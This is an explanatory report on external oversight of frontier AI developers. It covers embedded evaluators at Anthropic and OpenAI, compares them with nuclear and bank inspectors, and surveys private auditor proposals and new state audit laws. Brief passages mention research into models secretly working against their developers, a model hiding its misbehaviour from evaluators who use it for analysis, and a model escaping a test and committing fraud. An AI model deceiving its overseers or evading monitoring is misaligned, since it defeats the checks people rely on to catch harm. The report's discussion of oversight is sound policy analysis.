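The government institutes can test only what a company submits. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, and can also read internal documents, question staff and study unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and by late November both had done so, on very different terms.

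### Why evaluators moved inside

Testing a finished model shows what it can do, but much of the risk arises earlier. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Its staff were already using such models for research. A test before release would come too late to catch a problem with that use, and it wouldn't show whether the company's monitoring could detect a model misbehaving while staff used it.

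The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, began by measuring what models could do and has gradually moved to assessing risk at the companies that build them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that it would assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole instead of for a single model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach, which looked at the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

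METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but a reviewer who mostly reads the company's argument can do little more than point out its weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR needed the underlying data to find out how much AI was speeding up the research.

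### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA, six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The last exclusion could matter for safety, because a change in architecture can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

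Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public as long as it does not reveal what they hide. Other evaluators may get less, since the company is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
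- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- In the third, they have access like an employee's and similar publication rights to the second tier. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face.

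METR had published its own conditions the day before. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. For experiments on unreleased models, it also asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to CNA, Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, so METR's bargaining seems to have had some effect, though a less established evaluator might not have done as well.

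### What OpenAI promised and what it delivered

OpenAI ran a small trial before either company made its promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under company escort on devices that stayed on the premises. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators were not free to disclose whether it had.

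In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from OpenAI's and the evaluators' announcements, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

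| Evaluator | What it will study | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can question |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
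| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI set out what Apollo can publish. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

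Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. She also argues that employees help evaluators find things the evaluators have overlooked, which is harder if the company chooses which employees they speak to. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

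These are useful research projects, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. As thezvi notes, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi also reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly over how they shared information with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

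### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the most detailed outside study so far of research inside a frontier developer. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration AI itself had caused, and whether anything would soon slow it down. These questions matter because a company whose AI speeds up its research could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready.

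Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of its training methods, headcounts, records of AI use and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented", though Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

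METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

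The result depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do. Progress on tasks that a computer can easily mark may also overstate progress on other tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team.

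The reason the pace increased is harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company equally. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next year, but was not confident that it understood all the potential bottlenecks.

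### The public report and the private one

METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

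METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "about two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

A doubling also has consequences under Anthropic's scaling policy, which treats it as a sign that AI may be automating research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its listing document in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra believes,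 based on METR's findings and the policy's wording, that the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see its unredacted version.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have made this comparison from published documents, which makes it the best evidence so far for letting outside evaluators work inside a company. The evidence that these evaluators can change what a company does is weaker. Anthropic announced the delay to its next pretraining run 25 days after METR's report appeared, but nothing public shows that METR's findings influenced the decision.

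### The redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose that material had been removed and explain which findings depended on it. METR admitted that, because of the redactions, the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

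Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR is worried about.

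That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a poor one against showing them to a government agency that could keep them secret. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Anthropic also has both safety and commercial reasons to withhold details, so outsiders can't tell which explains a particular redaction.

McCandlish said this study was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September, because the work with METR had begun earlier in the year. The November report is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave under the October terms, which allow only narrow redactions. A better test will come when the embedded team wants to publish something that the company would prefer to keep private.

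### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners. American regulators have long placed staff inside banks and nuclear plants, and those staff have much stronger legal rights there than any AI evaluator has.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. A site normally has at least two, and visiting specialists help them. Federal rules give resident inspectors the same immediate access as a regular plant employee, which is close to what Altman promised. The operator must give them free office space, and its employees may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can spend at most seven years at one site, to keep them from becoming too close to the people they watch. They can't normally shut a plant themselves, but the NRC can fine the operator or order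 a shutdown.

Large banks get bigger teams of examiners. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, and the Federal Reserve had others there. Examiners can look into any of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies usually rotate the lead examiners every few years, and senior examiners who leave must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised.

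| | METR at Anthropic | Nuclear resident inspectors | Examiners at a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Six | Normally at least two per site | Often dozens |
| Right of entry | Anthropic's permission | Federal law | Federal law |
| Who pays them | METR, from donations | The NRC, mostly from fees on operators | Public agencies, partly from fees on banks |
| What can follow a finding | Publication | Fines, orders or shutdown | Fines, orders or removal of executives |

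Small teams of inspectors are enough at a nuclear plant because the plant changes slowly and the inspectors check it against detailed written rules. An AI developer changes its models and methods every few weeks, and evaluators have few comparable rules to check it against.

Even so, inspectors can miss serious problems, and regulators can hesitate to use their legal power to stop a plant. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The resident inspectors had not recognised the danger. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001 so the operator could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002.

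### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve described a similar hesitation in its review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank popular with technology companies. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

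Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the review, which came out the following month. It blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had underestimated some of the dangers and acted too slowly on others. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noticed as early as 2020 that it managed interest-rate risk poorly in some respects, but they issued no formal finding about this until November 2022, four months before the bank failed. At the time of the collapse, they were planning to lower its rating for this risk and were still preparing an enforcement action over its management, after months of work.

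The review found that supervisors had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. AI evaluators will face a worse version of this problem, because their evidence is usually less certain than a bank's accounts. For example, METR's estimate is compatible with both a modest acceleration and a tripling, so a developer that didn't want to slow down could always ask for another study.

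One remedy is to agree in advance on what happens after a finding. An agreement could require the board to answer a serious warning in writing within two weeks, and let the evaluators take the warning to a government agency if the answer is inadequate. The developer could still disagree, but it could not leave a serious warning unanswered in a list of 31 others.

### Money, selection and six people

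METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Accenture has closer ties to the company it evaluates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Accenture's consultants may do honest work, but a harsh report could cost the firm much more than the evaluation contract.

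Donations remove that conflict, but they don't make an evaluator fully independent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which evaluators to let in, and METR can't do its main work without their permission. METR has criticised Anthropic twice in 2026 and kept its access, which is encouraging, but a company under more pressure might prefer a gentler evaluator. Nuclear plant operators pay for their inspections, mostly through compulsory fees, but they can't choose the inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report. Amodei has proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, and such a law could let someone other than the companies choose them.

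Capacity would remain a problem. The security specialist Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR's November study examined one subject and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, which suggests that six people could complete around ten such studies a year. That would be enough to check a developer's most important claims, but not to follow every training run or read every alert.

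METR already uses AI to help its staff with analysis. In the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. During the Anthropic study, METR used the free model access mostly for data analysis. If evaluators rely on the company's own model, one that had learned to hide misbehaviour might help to analyse the evidence against it, so they should check samples by hand and repeat the important analyses with another company's model.

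## Licensed private auditors

METR's embedded team works only where a developer invites it, and few other groups could do the same work. Some researchers and legislators would prefer a market of government-licensed private audit firms that work for developers. The government would need enough experts to judge the auditors, but not enough to examine every model itself.

### Regulatory markets

The law professor Gillian Hadfield and the future Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and set out a fuller version in 2023. Under their design, a government decides what results an industry must achieve and licenses private regulators whose methods look capable of achieving them. Every company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, inspects its clients and penalises any that break the rules. The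 government measures the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

A government might set a maximum rate of serious crashes for self-driving cars. One private regulator might require a long programme of road tests. Another might monitor every car remotely and take a fleet off the road if it detected a suspicious pattern. Car makers would choose the method that suited them, and the government would use the crash rate to judge whether it worked.

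Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to keep up with the technology better than a public agency would, since they can pay staff more and can profit from inventing a better test. But the design depends on outcomes that a government can measure. Cars crash often enough for a government to compare two regulators within a few years, but a dangerous AI model might cause no disaster for a decade, and until it did, a lax regulator could look as good as a strict one. The government would have to measure something else, such as how long experts need to get past a model's safeguards, and private regulators might then concentrate on that measure and neglect other aspects of safety.

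### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A legislature would authorise a public commission to license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standard. A developer could ask any of these bodies for a certificate, and that body would audit the developer about once a year. In exchange, nobody could sue the developer over harm that a customer caused by misusing its models. The certificate would cover the whole company rather than each model, because developers change their models almost weekly.

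If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud pensioners, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. They could sue the developer if the model had instead escaped from a test inside the company and committed the fraud by itself, or if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

A certifier could withdraw a developer's certificate for breaking the standard, and the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its legal protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid a careless certifier. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence, because one revocation could expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits.

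Ball prefers several private bodies to one agency partly because every interest group, including professions that want protection from AI, would lobby a single regulator. He defends the legal protection by comparing developers with telephone companies, which victims of phone fraud can't sue. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train a model to refuse criminal requests and can monitor how customers use it, and the threat of lawsuits is one reason to spend money on both. After a large disaster, the developer may also be the only party rich enough to compensate the victims. To account for this, Ball suggests that the protection could weaken or end above some level of harm, for example $500 million in property damage.

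California considered a milder version of this exchange. Earlier drafts of a state bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general approve private certifiers for three years at a time. If somebody sued the developer of a certified model over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Legislators removed the presumption before the bill passed.

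### What the new state laws require

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. An analysis for the California Assembly lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor and technology trade associations as opponents. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organisations", AI auditors that the agency designates as experts in assessing risk. Applicants must describe their staff's qualifications, their methods and how they manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity as grounds. Developers don't have to hire an auditor. Auditors may charge them market rates but can't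 make the fee depend on the result. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it protects the developer much less than it would have under the original bill.

A companion law signed the same day, AB 1405, covers ordinary AI auditors. After 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with state law without registering with the same agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registration is far easier than designation under SB 813. The auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and its audit procedure, and pays a fee, but doesn't have to pass an examination. The auditor must tell the client about any important gaps in the evidence or access it received, and it can't audit a system that it helped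 to build. An auditor's employee can't negotiate for a job with the client while working on the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have imposed a 12-month waiting period after an audit before auditors could accept such a job, but the final law has none.

The agency can remove a registered auditor for breaking these rules, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The agency estimated that the programme in a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

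Neither California law requires frontier developers to be audited, but Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, does. The requirement takes effect in January 2028 and covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Every year the auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the act, including its own safety framework, and assess the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. The company has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state.

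An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the company to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The company may make the auditor read documents on its premises and limit note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the auditor's fee.

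| | Illinois auditor | Registered auditor in California | Verification organisation in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it? | No licence; it must have demonstrated competence | The state registers it | The state judges its expertise |
| What can it see? | Whatever is reasonably necessary for the audit | What the client provides | What the client provides |
| What can it decide? | Whether the company has substantially complied | Whether the client's controls are adequate, and how to fix them | How risky a system is, by its own methods |
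| Must a developer hire one? | Yes, every year | Not under this law | No |
| What can follow a bad report? | Publication, and a lawsuit by the attorney general | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic |

None of these auditors can block a model's release. California will approve auditors, but frontier developers won't have to use them. Illinois requires an audit but lets the developer choose any competent firm. Neither state sets the kind of outcomes Hadfield and Clark proposed. An Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a company follows the company's own framework, so the product may go untested, as it can when only a company's process is certified.

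The penalties in Illinois are also small. Levi and colleagues put them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A public finding of non-compliance might worry the company more, especially if its customers or insurers read the report.

### How much an audit can promise

"Audit" can mean anything from a few weeks with a model to years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish these. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Several co-authors work for evaluators that could gain business from the idea, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

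They want auditors to check a company's claims about its safety and security, and to compare its practices with regulations and with the best in the industry. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. The audits would include models that the company uses only internally.

| Level | Typical length | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
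|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
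| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company secretly makes a copy of its model without safeguards and lets its researchers use it. At the first level, the auditor tests the version it receives and finds nothing wrong. At the second, it confirms that customers get the version it tested, but it could still miss the copy. At the third, it compares the company's computing use with its declared training runs, so it would probably notice the copy if making it took a lot of computation. Only the fourth level is meant to catch a company that hides a small project and falsifies the records.

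Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's access at Anthropic is probably closest to the second. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They say the cost estimates are very uncertain. The fourth level would need ways to verify computer hardware that do not yet work at the scale required, and its main use might be to check an agreement between rival governments. SB 315 does not specify a level. Its access terms would permit a second-level audit, but a company could probably satisfy them with a shallower one.

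An audit may also be out of date within months because the company has changed. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach conditions to each certificate, such as the version of the model and its safeguards, and downgrade the certificate automatically when any of these change. Faster-changing systems would need automatic monitoring between the deeper reviews. To oversee the auditors, they suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

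### When being strict pays

Suppose an auditor finds a weak safeguard, and the developer hints that it would prefer a more flexible firm next year. Being strict pays the auditor only if

*p × V > F*

where *p* is the chance that somebody catches a lax audit, *V* is the value of the licence the auditor would then lose, and *F* is the profit that leniency would win.

Let the licence be worth $20 million in future profits, and let leniency win three more years of work at a profit of $1 million a year. The licensing agency repeats one audit in ten and recognises a lax one half the time, so *p* is 5%. The expected loss from being lax is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. Leniency gains $3 million, so the auditor has a financial reason to overlook the safeguard. Several repairs could change this result:

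- **More re-checks.** The agency would have to repeat more than three audits in ten, which would raise *p* above 15%.
- **Liability.** If a lax auditor also had to pay damages, the damages would need to exceed $40 million.
- **Rotation.** If the auditor could keep the client for only one more year, leniency would gain $1 million, and the two sides would be equal.
- **Random assignment and pooled fees.** If an agency assigned auditors by lot and paid them from a common fund, pleasing the developer would win no work at all, and *F* would fall close to zero.

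The problem is worse in frontier AI because auditors have so few potential clients. If an auditor has *n* equally profitable clients and would lose one by being strict, then *F* is *V*/*n*, and strictness is profitable only if *p* is greater than 1/*n*. The chance of being caught therefore has to exceed 1% for an auditor with 100 clients, but 25% for one with four. If every developer avoided strict auditors, a strict auditor would lose its whole business, and no realistic chance of being caught would be enough to make strictness profitable.

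Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues note that frontier AI auditors may find such a limit hard to meet. An audit firm could take on clients in other industries, but this would strengthen its incentive to be rigorous only if those clients would also leave once it was caught being lax.

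The formula leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many auditors honest even when cheating would be profitable. It also mistakenly treats a firm as one person, as the best-known failure in accounting shows.

### Financial auditors

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents. The firm gave up its right to audit listed companies in 2002 and soon collapsed, although the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

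Andersen's licence was worth far more than Enron's fees, but the partners who ran the Enron account gained directly from keeping the client happy, while everyone else at the firm shared the loss. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to audit clients and requiring the lead partner on each audit to rotate every five years. Both rules reduce what an individual partner can gain from being lenient. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues model their auditor of auditors on this board.

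In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors choose many risky audits, so the overall share is probably lower. Inspection exposes weak work, but a company's directors still choose its auditor, and the company still pays for the audit.

### Credit-rating agencies before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned thousands of American home loans into securities, and many investors could buy only those with a high rating. The bank selling the security chose the agency and paid it. If one agency seemed too strict, the bank could take its next deal to another.

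American regulators had officially recognised the main agencies since 1975 but had little power to supervise them until 2006. Courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech, so investors rarely won lawsuits. In the formula, *p* was close to zero, and a few large banks controlled most of *F*. The federal commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

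Assigning agencies to deals at random would have removed the reward for leniency, which rotating staff would not have done because banks would have kept bringing deals to the lenient agencies. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind, but the final law required a study first, and regulators never adopted the system.

The best evidence that assignment can work comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their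 measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Measuring pollution is also much easier than checking an AI developer's claim that it can control its models.

### The certifiers of PIP breast implants

European governments designate private firms, called notified bodies, to certify medical devices, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. Under this arrangement, TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors normally announced their visits, so PIP could hide the silicone beforehand.

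Random assignment would probably not have helped, because an equally unprepared inspector from another firm would have seen the same clean factory. The inspectors needed to arrive without warning, test the implants and compare the silicone PIP bought with what it claimed to use. In 2017 the EU changed its rules to require unannounced visits at least once every five years and to tighten control of the notified bodies. An appeal court in Paris held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence in 2021, although the firm said PIP had deceived it too. Liability can give certifiers a reason to inspect more carefully, but this judgment came more than ten years after the fraud ended.

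An AI developer could mislead an auditor in a similar way by supplying a model with better safeguards than the one its staff use. The access terms in Illinois would allow an auditor to ask for the company's records, but they don't mention unannounced visits.

### London's nominated advisers

When asked for a working example of competing private regulators, Ball pointed to AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. Every company on AIM must retain a nominated adviser, usually a small investment bank, which confirms that the company is fit to join and then advises it on the rules. If the adviser resigns, trading in the company's shares stops. A company that fails to find a replacement within a month loses its listing.

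This rule has continued to work well because an adviser can impose a serious penalty by leaving, without a regulator's permission. No AI auditor has that power. A similar rule for AI could bar a developer from releasing new models whenever it had no auditor in good standing.

Advisers have often been too lenient about which companies they let onto AIM. In 2007 the exchange fined one adviser, Nabarro Wells, £250,000 for not checking companies properly. Joseph Gerakos, Mark Lang and Mark Maffett found in 2013 that companies on AIM did worse after listing than similar companies on traditionally regulated exchanges. Many advisers also earn fees from selling the company's shares, and those fees depend on the listing going ahead. Banning advisers from doing other business with their clients would address this conflict of interest. The exchange also has a conflict, since it licenses the advisers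 and earns money from listings, so a body with no stake in the number of listings would be a better licensor. A state that licenses AI auditors could have a similar conflict if it wants AI companies to stay.

AIM's investors choose a risky market and can spread their money across many companies. But people harmed by an AI model may never have dealt with its developer, which is a reason to tolerate less leniency from AI auditors.

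### Applying the repairs to AI

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from pooled fees would do the most to remove an AI auditor's reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues don't settle on a payment method, but for the third level they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. In Illinois, the emergency management agency can already divide the cost of running the law among large developers. Legislators could let it collect the auditors' fees in the same way and choose which firm audits each company.

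Assignment works only if there are enough competent firms to choose from. If only three could do a second-level audit, and one had recently advised the developer, the agency would have two to choose from. Frequent rotation would use up a small pool faster, and each new firm might spend months learning how the company works. Heavy liability could shrink the pool further, since a nonprofit with a budget of a few million dollars can't risk a billion-dollar claim. Capping damages, except for auditors who lie, would keep some of the deterrent without driving small firms away.

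The timing makes a shortage of auditors more likely. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to have auditors by the end of 2026, and the Illinois duty starts in January 2028. California has until that same month to set its criteria for designating auditors, and its registry may not open until 2029, so the first auditors will probably start work before any state has checked whether they are competent.

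## An industry body under government supervision

A supervised self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency. Every company in the industry has to join the same body, so it can be strict without losing clients, whereas a developer that dislikes its auditor's report can usually hire a different auditor the next year. American stockbrokers have worked under such a system since the 1930s. In 2026 Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury Secretary each backed a version for frontier AI.

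### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how FINRA works and proposes adapting it to AI. A firm has to belong to FINRA before it can trade securities. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

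FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. A major revision needs public comment and the SEC's approval, and the process often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it.

If a firm sold risky bonds to pensioners to earn a high commission, FINRA's examiners might notice the pattern in the firm's records. FINRA could fine the firm, make it repay its customers, or bar the people responsible. The firm could appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. A barred broker can't simply move to a competitor, because the competitor has to belong to FINRA too.

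The SEC originally interfered much less. An August 2026 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes an early SEC chairman, William O. Douglas, who wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the industry's rules. The article warns that an AI body would probably also become slower and more like an ordinary agency each time the government tightened its control.

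### The 2026 proposals

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, suggested in April that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum, which can't penalise its members, into a body like FINRA.

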